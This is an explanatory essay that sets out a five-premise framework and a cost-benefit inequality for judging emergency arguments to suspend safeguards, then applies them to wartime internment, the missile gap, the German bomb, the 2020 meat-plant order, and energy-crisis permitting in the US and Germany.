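# Emergency Arguments for Suspending Long-Term Safeguards, from Wartime to AI Competition

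## What the emergency argument says

An emergency argument is the claim that a grave and urgent danger justifies suspending a safeguard now and dealing with the consequences later. Governments have made it in wars, epidemics and fuel shortages, usually about rules that protect the environment, public safety or civil rights. Some politicians and company executives now make it about artificial intelligence, where the danger is that a rival country builds the strongest systems first. Most people who make the argument accept that the rule is a good one but say it is too dangerous to follow for now.

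A hypothetical case shows the parts of the emergency argument. Rain upstream has swollen a river, and the mayor of a town on its bank wants to build an earth levee. State law requires a soil survey first, because water can tunnel through sandy ground beneath a levee and make it collapse. The survey takes three weeks. The mayor asks the town council to let construction start tomorrow and to postpone the survey until after the flood.

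Her request sounds like one claim about a river, but it needs five separate things to be true:

1. Threat premise: the danger is real and as grave as the speaker claims. (The river will flood the town.)
2. Time premise: the harm will arrive before the ordinary procedure can finish. (The water will crest in six days.)
3. Obstacle premise: the safeguard is what holds up the response, so suspending it brings real speed. (Earth, machines and drivers are ready and waiting for the survey.)
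4. Repair premise: suspending the safeguard does less harm than it averts, and people can make that harm good later. (If part of the levee turns out to stand on sand, the town can rebuild it in the summer.)
5. Return premise: officials will restore the safeguard when the danger has passed. (The next levee will get its survey.)
6. Therefore the council should suspend the safeguard now.

Any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. If the only bulldozer in the county is in a repair shop for the next month, the river is still as dangerous as the mayor says, but the survey is delaying nothing. Evidence for one premise also does little to support the others. Photographs of brown water support the threat premise, but they are no evidence that the survey is causing the delay or that next year's council will bring the survey back. A council member who is 80 percent sure of each of the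 five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure that all of them are true. (They are not quite independent, since a faster river makes both the threat and the time premise more likely.) A one-in-three chance may still be worth taking when a town is at stake.

International law sets similar conditions for a state that breaks an obligation to another state in a crisis and pleads necessity. The UN's International Law Commission drafted them, and they appear in the Centre for International Law's edition of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state may plead necessity only if it faces "a grave and imminent peril", its act is the only way to meet that peril, and the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation or of the international community. The obligation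 binds again once the peril is over, and the state may still owe compensation. All five premises have a rough counterpart in these rules, but the legal version of the obstacle premise is stricter, because the mayor would have to show that nothing else, including sandbags, could save the town. Unlike her argument, the law also bars the plea if the state contributed to the emergency, so it would probably fail for a mayor who had neglected the riverbank through ten dry years.

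Someone who claims there is an emergency needs others to agree. Rubenstein (2015), in *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action*, urges scholars to study emergency claims rather than emergencies. Particular people tell a particular audience that a situation is an emergency, and the audience accepts, ignores or rejects the claim. Theorists of emergency power disagree about who should make the final decision, but on Rubenstein's account the audience is at least entitled to reject the claim.

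### Why long-term safeguards give way

The soil survey is a long-term safeguard, meaning a rule that imposes a cost or delay today to prevent harm that is late, uncertain or spread over many people. A levee built on sand may not fail for fifteen years, if it ever does, and the people who will live behind it may not have moved to town yet. A ban on smoking beside a fuel tanker is not a long-term safeguard, because a fire would immediately harm the people standing there, and even a mayor in a hurry doesn't propose lifting it.

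At the council meeting, everyone can see that the survey would take three weeks and leave a row of bulldozers idle. But it would only slightly reduce the chance of a disaster that nobody present can picture, and the people who would gain most are not in the room. Rubenstein makes a related complaint about emergency claims in general, that they often discriminate against victims of chronic bad situations. Long-term safeguards exist largely to address slow problems of that sort.

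Blame also falls unevenly. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) cites the journalist James Fallows's observation that nobody can prove an American politician wrong for backing more counterterrorism measures. If no attack comes, the politician can say the measures worked, and if one comes, that the country needed more of them. Anyone who argued for less takes the blame for every later attack. The mayor has the same protection. If the town stays dry, she can say her levee saved it, and if the levee collapses in fifteen years, she will have retired. Mueller and Stewart think politicians overrate this pressure. They point to Ronald Reagan, who responded to the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American marines in Lebanon with a few speeches and eventually a withdrawal, and then won re-election. They chose their examples to make the point, though,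 so the examples show at most that politicians can sometimes respond with restraint and stay in office.

### The forms a suspension takes

Suspending a safeguard means setting it aside for a stated period or purpose without repealing it. Governments have several legal ways to do this, some of which require them to act much more openly than others.

The most formal version of the argument is derogation, a lawful and limited departure from a treaty's rights obligations during an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) explains the procedure under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim it. The government must also immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it is departing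 from and why, and notify them again when the derogation ends. Measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires in duration, territory or subject matter. States may never derogate from some protections, including the bans on torture and slavery. The *Human Rights Committee COVID Statement* (2020) confirmed that states could derogate temporarily to fight the pandemic, on the same conditions.

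Derogation usually goes with a state of emergency, a formal declaration that gives a government powers it does not normally have. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a study of 351 current and defunct constitutions, finds that about 90 percent of today's constitutions have emergency provisions and that at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014. Most such provisions let the executive restrict movement, assembly and strikes, and censor the press. The study calls them paradoxical because they aim to restore constitutional order by temporarily suspending it.

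The remaining forms draw less attention and apply well beyond treaty rights. With a statutory waiver, the law lets a named official lift a requirement on stated conditions. For example, a governor might waive a requirement for levee work in a flooding county. An emergency authorisation lets a product reach users before the ordinary approval is complete, as the US Food and Drug Administration allowed for the first Covid-19 vaccines in December 2020. A shortened review keeps the safeguard but allows less time for it, such as two days of drilling instead of three weeks. With non-enforcement, the rule remains law, but the state inspector lets it be known that he will fine nobody.

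Non-enforcement is the hardest of these to police, since there may be no document and so no expiry date. Whole emergencies can also go undeclared. A committee of the International Law Association reviewed three decades of state practice and found that some governments declared an emergency and notified the treaty bodies, others declared one only at home, and others took emergency measures without declaring anything.

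### Repeal, trade-offs and added protection

Repeal removes a rule for good, so whoever proposes it has to argue that the rule is a bad one. The mayor, however, grants that surveys are worth having in an ordinary year, which is why her argument needs the return premise. Without it, she would in effect be asking for repeal.

A suspension also differs from an ordinary cost-benefit trade-off. Suppose the council decides, after the usual hearings, that levees under a metre high need no survey because the survey costs more than the damage it prevents. It has weighed the rule and changed it, and urgency played no part. The UN Human Rights Committee draws a comparable line between derogation and the limits that the Covenant allows on some rights in normal times. It considers ordinary limits on movement and assembly generally sufficient in a natural catastrophe, a demonstration that turns violent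 or a major industrial accident. A government that uses emergency powers in such cases may gain very little beyond what ordinary limits already allow.

Some emergency measures add a protection instead of removing one. In January 1974, less than three months after the Arab oil embargo began, the U.S. *Emergency Highway Energy Conservation Act* (1974) sought to save fuel by barring federal approval of highway projects in any state whose speed limit exceeded 55 miles per hour. The provision was due to lapse on 30 June 1975, or earlier if the President declared the fuel shortage over.

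Drivers slowed down, and highway deaths fell from 55,511 in 1973 to 46,402 in 1974, according to the Transportation Research Board's *55* (1984), a review that Congress requested. *55* attributes 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 9,100 fewer deaths to the limit, and the rest to reduced driving, safer vehicles and roads, and better emergency care. Segal (1987), in *Limits for Motor Vehicles*, gives lower counts for both years but nearly the same drop. Segal writes that Congress cancelled the limit's expiry date in December 1974, after the embargo had ended, because it now valued the limit for safety. Congress repealed the national limit in December 1995, according to the Federal Highway Administration.

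An emergency measure can therefore outlive its emergency for a legitimate reason, so persistence alone does not prove abuse. The 55 mph limit also developed the usual weakness of a long-term safeguard, because every driver noticed the extra travel time but nobody could identify the people whose lives it had saved. The Transportation Research Board estimated that by 1983 the limit was saving 2,000 to 4,000 lives a year and adding about a billion hours of travel, or some seven hours for each highway user. In 37 states, more than half of drivers on 55 mph roads were breaking the limit.

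### The basic test

The five premises are all matters of degree, and a short inequality shows how they combine. Let p be the chance of the harm, L its size, e the share of it that the suspension prevents, and C the cost of suspending. Suspending pays only if

p × e × L > C

Mueller and Stewart judge security spending the same way. They multiply the probability of an attack by the losses it would cause and by the reduction in risk, then compare the product with the cost.

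Suppose that, in units of $100,000, the flood would do damage of L = 1,000 and C = 20, and that e = 0.1. The left side is then 100p, so the suspension is justified only if the probability of a flood is greater than 0.2. If e is 0.02 instead, the left side is 20p, and p would have to exceed 1. That is impossible, so the suspension is not justified even if the flood is certain.

Those two results differ only because of e, the share of the damage that the *suspension* prevents. The levee as a whole may prevent far more. Suppose a new forecast puts the crest four weeks off. A levee begun tomorrow would prevent 60 percent of the damage, and one begun after the survey would prevent 50 percent, so e is 0.1. If the later levee would prevent 58 percent, e is 0.02. A mayor who credits the suspension with the full 60 percent makes her case look six times as strong as it is in the first example, and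 thirty times in the second. Shares can be small in practice. The Transportation Research Board estimated that the 55 mph limit was saving fuel equal to about a tenth of the shortfall during the embargo.

The threat premise is about p and L, the time and obstacle premises are about e, and the repair and return premises are about C, which is mostly a risk of later loss. If there is one chance in 50 that the levee stands on sand and fails in a later flood, at a loss of 1,000, then C is 20. If the survey rule never comes back and the town builds nine more levees without surveys, each with the same risk, C is 200. With e at 0.1, the threshold for p is then 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the mayor's case fails however likely the flood is.

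Often nobody knows p, but one can still solve the inequality for the threshold value of p, C / (e × L), and judge whether it is plausible. Mueller and Stewart did this for the extra $75 billion a year that American governments were spending on domestic security by 2009, generously assuming that the money cut the risk by 45 percent. If each attack does $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even only if it stops 1,667 attacks a year. (At that scale p is a yearly count of attacks rather than a probability.) For a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, with losses of $5 trillion, one attack in thirty years is enough.

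That second figure shows how the test can go wrong. A large enough L pushes the threshold towards zero, so anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome seems able to justify a suspension. Mueller and Stewart reply that a government that fears a nuclear bomb should spend on stopping nuclear bombs, not on general protection. Likewise, a huge L supports suspending a safeguard only if e is the share of that particular loss that the suspension would prevent.

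Passing the test is also not enough. The test compares suspending the rule with leaving it alone, and there is usually an option in between. Suppose two days of drilling along the weakest stretch would leave e at 0.09 and cut C to 5. Dropping those two days as well gains the town 10p and adds 15 to C, which is a net loss at any p. Waiting a day for a better forecast can also have value, which economists call option value. Some rules, such as the Covenant's ban on torture, may not be suspended however large p × e × L is.

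The most extreme form of the time premise is that there is no time to think at all. Elaine Scarry, who wrote *Thinking in an Emergency*, told the Boston Review that governments often make this claim falsely, and that people can deliberate in advance and turn their decisions into protocols that let them act fast. A town at risk of flooding, for example, can practice its response in a dry year.

The wartime, pandemic and energy cases test whether each premise was true when officials relied on it, and whether anyone was in a position to check. The AI case tests whether the premises hold for a competition whose outcome is still unknown, and whether they support dropping safeguards or adding them.

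## Whether the threat is real

The threat premise is that the danger is as real and as grave as the mayor says, and any resident of the town with the levee can test it by walking down to the river. Governments more often warn of things that only their own officers can see, such as a spy network or a foreign missile factory, and everyone else has to decide whether to believe them. In four American cases, enough records survive to compare what people claimed with what they knew.

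### The removal of Japanese Americans

On 19 February 1942, ten weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let military commanders exclude anyone from areas they designated. General John DeWitt, who commanded the defence of the West Coast, imposed a night curfew on people of Japanese descent and then ordered them out. The army removed about 120,000 people, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and sent most to inland camps without a hearing. It called this a military necessity, arguing that some of them would spy for Japan or commit sabotage and that it could not tell which ones.

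The Supreme Court accepted the claim twice. In 1943 it unanimously upheld the curfew, as *Supreme Court Errors That Persist* recounts, and in 1944 it upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, a Californian who had refused to leave. According to Citizendium's *Korematsu v. United States*, the majority saw no reason to reject the army's judgment that nobody could quickly identify the disloyal few.

The government already had evidence against that judgment. Early in 1942 Kenneth Ringle, a naval intelligence officer, had estimated that less than 3 percent of Japanese Americans, about 3,500 people nationwide, might act as agents or saboteurs, and that the authorities already knew or held the most dangerous of them. Charles Fahy, who represented the government before the Supreme Court as Solicitor General, did not tell the justices about Ringle's report. Lawyers in his own department had warned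 that silence "might approximate the suppression of evidence", as Katyal wrote in *Confession of Error*, a 2011 post from his time as acting Solicitor General. Fahy also did not mention that the FBI and the Federal Communications Commission had discredited a central allegation, that Japanese Americans were sending radio signals to enemy submarines.

The army had also changed its explanation for not holding individual hearings. In the first version of his final report, DeWitt wrote that time had not been the problem, because he believed no investigation could separate the loyal from the disloyal. Government lawyers were about to argue that there had been no time for hearings. War Department officials rewrote the passage and destroyed the records of the original, according to a 1983 court petition archived by Densho, an organisation that preserves Japanese American history. The legal historian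 Peter Irons and the researcher Aiko Herzig-Yoshinaga found the hidden papers four decades later, according to FindLaw's *Korematsu v. United States Case Summary*, and in 1984 a federal judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, threw out Korematsu's conviction.

*Personal Justice Denied*, the 1983 report of the Commission on Wartime Relocation and Internment of Civilians, which Congress had set up to review the episode, concluded that military necessity had not justified the order and blamed "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership". It found no documented act of espionage or sabotage by a Japanese American on the West Coast. But DeWitt had told the War Department in February 1942 that the absence of sabotage so far was a disturbing sign that sabotage was coming. Since actual sabotage would also have confirmed the threat, no evidence could count against it under his reasoning.

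Hawaii offers a rough comparison. Japan had actually bombed it, and nearly 158,000 people of Japanese ancestry lived there, more than a third of the population. By the army's reasoning, the danger should have been greatest there. Yet the authorities in Hawaii took fewer than 2,000 of them into custody during the war, and no wave of sabotage followed. The comparison is not perfect, because martial law gave the army in Hawaii other means of control and the islands' economy could not run without these residents. But martial law suggests that a less drastic measure could have worked, and if the authorities could set the threat aside because they needed workers, it was probably not as grave as DeWitt claimed.

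### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if they rushed. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. Politicians called the difference the missile gap. They used it to justify new weapons rather than to suspend a particular safeguard, but the declassified records show in detail how officials arrived at such a frightening estimate.

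The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the figure of 500, which predates the missile, to estimates of Soviet bombers, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American attachés counted 28 long-range Bison bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many, estimated the factory's capacity from its floor space, and added a second factory that nobody had seen. They projected about 500 bombers by the early 1960s, the same number they thought the Soviets would need to attack the United States.

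CIA economists then looked at the tail numbers on photographed Soviet planes. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building planes in batches of five, while the Air Force had assumed ten, so actual output was about half the estimate. The launch of Sputnik ended the debate over bombers before this finding could do much good, and the Air Force replaced its forecast of 500 Soviet bombers with one of 500 missiles.

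Evidence for those missiles was also thin. In November 1958 a panel of outside advisers expected the Soviets to carry out 20 to 30 more ICBM tests by the following July. By August they had carried out 15. American U-2 spy planes photographed the test range but no operational launch site elsewhere. Bird and Bird describe this as the difficulty of proving a negative, since only pictures of every possible site could show that there were no missiles. The Air Force, like DeWitt, took the lack of evidence as a sign that the evidence was hidden. It had more reason to do so than he did, because the Soviet Union was enormous and the planes had not covered most of it.

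The agencies issued a new projection in February 1960. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared it with the number of launchers that the Soviets really had:

| Date | Actual launchers | Most agencies' projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

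Satellites settled the question. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, and by the following summer analysts could rule out most of the suspected missile sites. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), since published by the State Department, cut the intelligence agencies' estimate to between 10 and 25 long-range launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. Even the new figure was too high, but the agencies were right in estimating that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

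Several people and institutions benefited from the overestimate of Soviet missiles. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, most of which the Air Force would own. In 1960 the Air Force expected the Soviets to have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was missing Soviet tests, worked for Convair, the company that built America's Atlas ICBM. Symington campaigned on the missile gap while seeking the presidency, as did John Kennedy, who narrowly won it. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in 1959 of mass-producing ICBMs and gained the prestige of an arsenal he didn't have. But self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the Army and Navy also overestimated the Soviet force, by a factor of about twelve, and had no obvious reason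 to.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. When war broke out, Germany had some of the world's best physicists and controlled the uranium mines of occupied Czechoslovakia. By 1942, when the United States began building a bomb in earnest, Allied scientists knew what a German bomb could do to London but almost nothing about the German programme. Their fear was reasonable but mistaken. Early that year the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and handed the research back to civilians.

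The Americans worked fast and put off problems that could wait, such as the radioactive waste from the plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. They also sent a scientific intelligence mission, Alsos, into Europe behind the advancing armies. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, read the captured papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb.

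According to Digital Commonwealth's summary of a later interview, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in 1944, convinced that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He soon saw how vast the work was and doubted that Germany could manage it during a war. He explains in the biography *Joseph Rotblat* that he stayed because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut. He resigned late that year, when he learned that they had given up long before. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

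According to Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009), security officers had a thick file of spying allegations against Rotblat, and his belongings vanished on the train journey home. He was also under orders not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he could not share the news about Germany that had led him to go.

Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed, and he reported their answers in a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Most often they had wanted to find out whether the theory was right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The argument about Japan was serious, but it was a new emergency argument about a different enemy, who had no prospect of a bomb, so it needed its own estimate of the danger and the alternatives. Instead, the project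 carried on under the authority it had gained from the first argument.

### The meat shortage of 2020

In April 2020, Covid-19 spread quickly through American slaughterhouses, where people work shoulder to shoulder in cold rooms, and state and local health officials began to close plants. On 12 April the chief executive of Smithfield, a large pork producer, warned that one closure was "pushing our country perilously close to the edge" of its meat supply. Two weeks later Tyson Foods ran newspaper advertisements with a similar message. By 28 April at least 16 plants were closed, according to FERN's *Meatpackers drafted Trump order on meat plants during Covid-19*. That day President Trump signed an executive order to keep meat plants running, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private industry.

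A House inquiry later obtained the companies' emails. *Now to Get Rid of Those Pesky Health Departments!* (2022), by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reports that three days after his warning, the Smithfield executive asked industry representatives to announce that there was plenty of meat, enough to export. The representatives complained to each other that he was "intentionally scaring people", and they looked for shortages but found none. A few days before the president signed the order, Tyson's lawyers had drafted a similar one.

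The subcommittee's staff call the shortage claims baseless, which goes too far. *Methods to Prevent Future Severe Animal Welfare Problems Caused by COVID-19* puts pork slaughterhouses at 40 to 45 percent of capacity in April and May, and farmers destroyed thousands of pigs they had nowhere to send. The staff also cite a projection that frozen pork could have filled grocery shelves for almost 14 months. The stock was 622 million pounds, less than two pounds per American. Americans eat about a pound of pork a week, so it would have lasted about two weeks on its own. The industry told Pork Business, in *Meatpackers Pushed “Baseless” Claims To Influence White House, Report Alleges*, that its concerns "were very real".

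The plants were back at 90 to 95 percent of capacity by the summer, and the country exported more pork in April 2020 than in any of the three previous Aprils. People could also eat chicken or beans instead. The real danger was probably a month or two of expensive pork and some empty shelves, whereas the companies had described something much closer to a food crisis.

Meanwhile, the plants were themselves a danger. At the five companies the subcommittee studied, more than 59,000 workers caught the virus in the first year and at least 269 died. *Livestock Plants and COVID-19 Transmission* (Taylor, Boulos and Almond, *PNAS*, 2020) tried to measure the effect on everyone else by comparing American counties with and without large livestock plants up to 21 July 2020. It adjusted for income, population density, age, race, household size, nursing homes, prisons and several other factors.

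Counties with a plant had 4 to 6 more cases per thousand people, over a baseline of 8, and 0.07 to 0.1 more deaths per thousand, over a baseline of 0.2. Nationally, that comes to 236,000 to 310,000 extra cases, 6 to 8 percent of the total, and 4,300 to 5,200 extra deaths. Taylor and colleagues estimated that for every worker who caught the virus at a plant, seven or eight local people who did not work there also caught it.

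Some poultry plants had federal waivers that let them process 175 birds a minute when the usual limit was 140. Faster lines can put workers closer together and make it harder to keep a mask on. Of the 120 poultry plants studied, 48 had waivers, 16 of them issued in 2020. The rise in cases around plants with waivers was about twice the rise around other poultry plants, and larger still for the 2020 waivers, though these estimates are less precise.

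Counties with plants might differ from others in ways that the adjustments missed, so Taylor and colleagues tested the association in three other ways. They used each county's livestock farming in 1959 to predict where plants would be today, since farming patterns from sixty years ago are unlikely to affect the spread of a new virus in any other way. They matched counties with plants to similar counties without them. They also followed 26 counties where plants closed for an average of nine days, and found that three to four weeks later, case growth there had fallen below the rate in counties without plants. The association held each time, but the paper avoids causal language because local outbreaks tend to subside anyway. UC Davis' *Meatpacking Plants Increased COVID-19 Cases in US Counties* describes a second study that also found an early rise around plants. Infection rates there later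 became similar to those elsewhere, partly because the plants had introduced protections for their workers.

### Who holds the evidence and who withdraws the claim

In all four cases, the people raising the alarm also held the evidence that could have refuted it. The War Department had its own files, the Manhattan Project had the Alsos findings, and the meat companies knew how much meat they had in storage. The Air Force withheld its list of suspected launch sites from the committee assigned to assess it until the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, demanded it. Outsiders could suspect that the claims were false but could not prove it. Judges, who usually defer to the military on such facts, saw only the evidence Fahy chose to give them.

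Some claims are easier to check. Anyone can compare President Trump's January 2025 declaration of a national energy emergency with published figures on oil and gas production.

It took about four years to correct the missile gap estimate, and about forty for the truth about the removal to come out. Satellites and the way the agencies worked both made much of the difference. Several agencies with rival interests assessed the same question, recorded their dissents in the estimate, and had to produce a new one every year. The corrected estimate was top secret, but the newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the gap for years, leaked it four days later.

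Someone who warns of a danger has no duty to announce that it has passed, whereas a government that derogates from a treaty must give notice when the derogation ends. By May 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, was recommending an end to the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, but Roosevelt's government waited until after the November election, a delay the Commission attributed to politics. According to Military Wiki, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in February 1961 that he saw no evidence of a large Soviet missile effort. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. It had other reasons for building them, but RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false missile gap helped set the pattern of the arms race for the rest of the Cold War.

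### When a false alarm is reasonable

The people who raised these alarms have a good defence, because missing a real threat can do far more harm than acting on a false alarm. In the basic test, suppose that C = 1 for suspending a safeguard, and that suspending it would prevent a loss of e × L = 100 if the danger is real. Acting is then worthwhile whenever p is above 1 percent. If a government acts on fifty alarms, each with a 2 percent chance of being true, on average 49 will be false, but the total C will be 50 and the loss prevented will be 100. Calling the government foolish because of the 49 mistakes would be judging it by information it did not have when it acted.

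The bomb project of 1942 fits this defence well. Nobody could look inside the German laboratories, and even a small chance that Hitler alone would have nuclear weapons was worth spending a great deal of money to guard against. The missile gap fits it in part. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", and in 1957 there was little evidence beyond a few rocket tests, and much was secret.

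But the defence excuses only people who could not have known better. Fahy's office had Ringle's estimate on file, and Smithfield could check its own pork supplies. The basic test also requires the measure to prevent some of the loss. If the authorities already knew or held the most dangerous suspects, as Ringle believed, removing everyone else prevented almost no further loss, and e was close to zero. Even on his upper figure of 3 percent, at least 97 of every 100 people the army removed posed no threat.

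People who can shift the harm of a false alarm onto others will raise too many. In 1942 the army called for removing Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the people removed were the ones who lost farms. Meat company executives did not work on the production line at the JBS plant in Cactus, Texas, where a doctor told the company that every Covid-19 patient in the local hospital was one of its employees or a relative of one.

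An alarm is also weaker evidence when the speaker gains from raising it. Suppose the town starts with a 10 percent chance of a flood in a given year. A neutral forecaster raises the alarm before 90 percent of floods and in 10 percent of the years without one, so an alarm raises the chance of a flood to 50 percent. Now suppose the forecaster owns the bulldozers, and still raises the alarm before 90 percent of floods but also in 60 percent of the years without one. An alarm then raises the chance only to about 14 percent. That may still be enough for the council to act on if the town is valuable and the measure costs little, but the council should not treat the chance as 50 percent.

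Uncertainty about a threat excuses emergency measures only until the evidence comes in. In early 1944 Rotblat thought a German bomb was unlikely, but he kept working at Los Alamos because he could not rule it out. By December the chance was close to zero, and by the same reasoning he decided to leave.

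## Whether there is no time: environmental rules in energy crises

A real danger can still leave time for the ordinary procedure, or it can come before any proposed response would be ready. Energy crises show both problems because the safeguard is usually an environmental review and the response is often something that takes years to build, such as a pipeline or a mine.

### Three clocks

The time premise depends on three lengths of time. Let H be the time until the harm arrives, S the time the safeguard takes, and R the time the response needs, once work starts, before it delivers anything. If a government keeps the safeguard, the response delivers after S + R. If it suspends the safeguard, the response delivers after R. The time premise holds only if

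R ≤ H < S + R

In the flood town, the river will crest in six days (H) and the survey takes three weeks (S). If a usable levee takes four days to build, it will be ready on day 4 without the survey and on day 25 with it, so the premise that there is no time holds. If the levee takes ten days, the town floods either way and skipping the survey gains nothing. If the river will not crest for six weeks, the town has time for both the survey and the levee.

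A deadline is harder to set for a fuel shortage than for a flood because a shortage can last for months. A pipeline that misses the first month of an embargo can still help in the fifth, so the time available for building it should be measured to the end of the shortage, not its start. If the shortage has no end in sight, skipping the review always helps somewhat because the fuel arrives sooner. But the fuel would still arrive while it was needed if the review went ahead, so the time saved is a reason to shorten reviews in general, not to suspend one in an emergency.

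### The Trans-Alaska pipeline

In 1968 oil companies found the largest oil field in North America at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's Arctic coast. The next year they applied to build an 800-mile pipeline south to the port of Valdez, most of it underground. Much of the route crosses permafrost, ground that stays frozen all year, and the oil would be hot. Arthur Lachenbruch of the US Geological Survey calculated in 1970 that a buried pipe at 80°C would thaw a cylinder of ground 20 to 30 feet across within a few years. Where the soil held a lot of ice, it could turn to slurry and the pipe could sag or break.

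Environmental groups sued to stop the Trans-Alaska Pipeline under the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970 and requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. A judge blocked the permit in April 1970. The Interior Department finished its study in March 1972, but an appeals court stopped the pipeline again in February 1973, this time because its right of way was wider than a 1920 law allowed.

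Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska proposed that Congress do more than change the width limit. His amendment declared that the government had satisfied the environmental law, and it barred nearly all further lawsuits. On 17 July 1973 the Senate split 49 to 49 on the amendment, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in its favour. The Senate passed the whole bill that day by 77 to 20, and the House passed its own version on 2 August.

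Congress had settled the main question before the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973. President Richard Nixon signed the Trans-Alaska Pipeline Authorization Act on 16 November, and the embargo ended in March 1974. Workers laid the first pipe a year later, and oil entered the line on 20 June 1977, 43 months after Nixon signed. The pipeline took far too long to relieve a five-month embargo, and no waiver could have made it fast enough.

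Supporters of the law can still make a good case. The companies had hoped to finish the pipeline in 1972, so without the lawsuits Alaskan oil might already have been flowing when the embargo began. The pipeline also helped in the next crisis. By 1980, when revolution and war had cut Iran's exports, it was carrying about 1.5 million barrels a day.

But the companies had planned to bury the pipeline they hoped to finish in 1972. The pipeline they built runs above ground for about 420 of its 800 miles, on supports designed to keep the permafrost frozen. The lawsuits were only part of the reason for the redesign, since government geologists had also raised the permafrost problem, but the injunction stopped the companies from laying pipe before they had solved it.

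### The Energy Mobilization Board

The Iranian revolution disrupted oil supplies in 1979, and American drivers queued for petrol again. In a televised speech on 15 July, President Jimmy Carter proposed an Energy Mobilization Board, modelled on the board that ran war production in the Second World War. Its members would choose priority energy projects, set deadlines for federal, state and local permits, and decide in place of any agency that missed its deadline. The House version also allowed federal law to be waived if the president and Congress approved.

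The deadlines were the more defensible part, because they would have shortened S without removing the rules. But shortening S would have done little for the drivers in the queues. Carter wanted much of the new fuel to come from factories that would turn coal and shale into liquid, and he set his targets for 1990. R was about a decade, while the queues had mostly gone by the autumn.

On 27 June 1980 the House voted 232 to 131 to send the compromise bill back to committee, which killed it. Republicans who disliked a federal board overriding the states had joined Democrats who feared it would weaken environmental laws. Exxon abandoned its huge shale project in Colorado in 1982, and oil prices collapsed in 1986. Nobody could have known this in 1980, but a ten-year response to a shortage depends on a guess about what the country will need in ten years, and skipping a review doesn't improve that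 guess.

### Germany's gas terminals

Germany faced a much tighter deadline in 2022. Russia, which had supplied more than half of Germany's gas imports, invaded Ukraine in February, cut flows through the Nord Stream pipeline from June and stopped them around the end of August. Germany had no terminal of its own for liquefied natural gas (LNG), gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it.

Parliament passed the LNG Acceleration Act in May, and it took effect on 1 June. The act let agencies skip the environmental impact assessment for listed projects if the assessment would delay a terminal that could ease a gas shortage. The public had much less time to object, and lawsuits no longer stopped construction automatically.

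At Wilhelmshaven, on the North Sea, Germany used a ship that turns liquefied natural gas (LNG) back into gas, so the site needed little more than a jetty and a connecting pipeline. Crews drove the first piles in May, before the Act took effect, and finished the jetty in mid-November. The first gas reached the grid on 21 December, so R was under eight months and the gas arrived during the winter that Germans were worried about. Ordinary approval for an LNG terminal usually takes years, so under the full procedure the gas would have missed that winter and probably the next. The three clocks fit the time premise better here than in any of the other energy cases.

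But Germany got through that winter mostly by other means. It had filled its gas stores by November, before any terminal opened. Households and factories used less gas, and Germany imported more by pipeline from Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium. The terminals supplied about 7 percent of Germany's gas imports in 2023 and about 8 percent in 2024.

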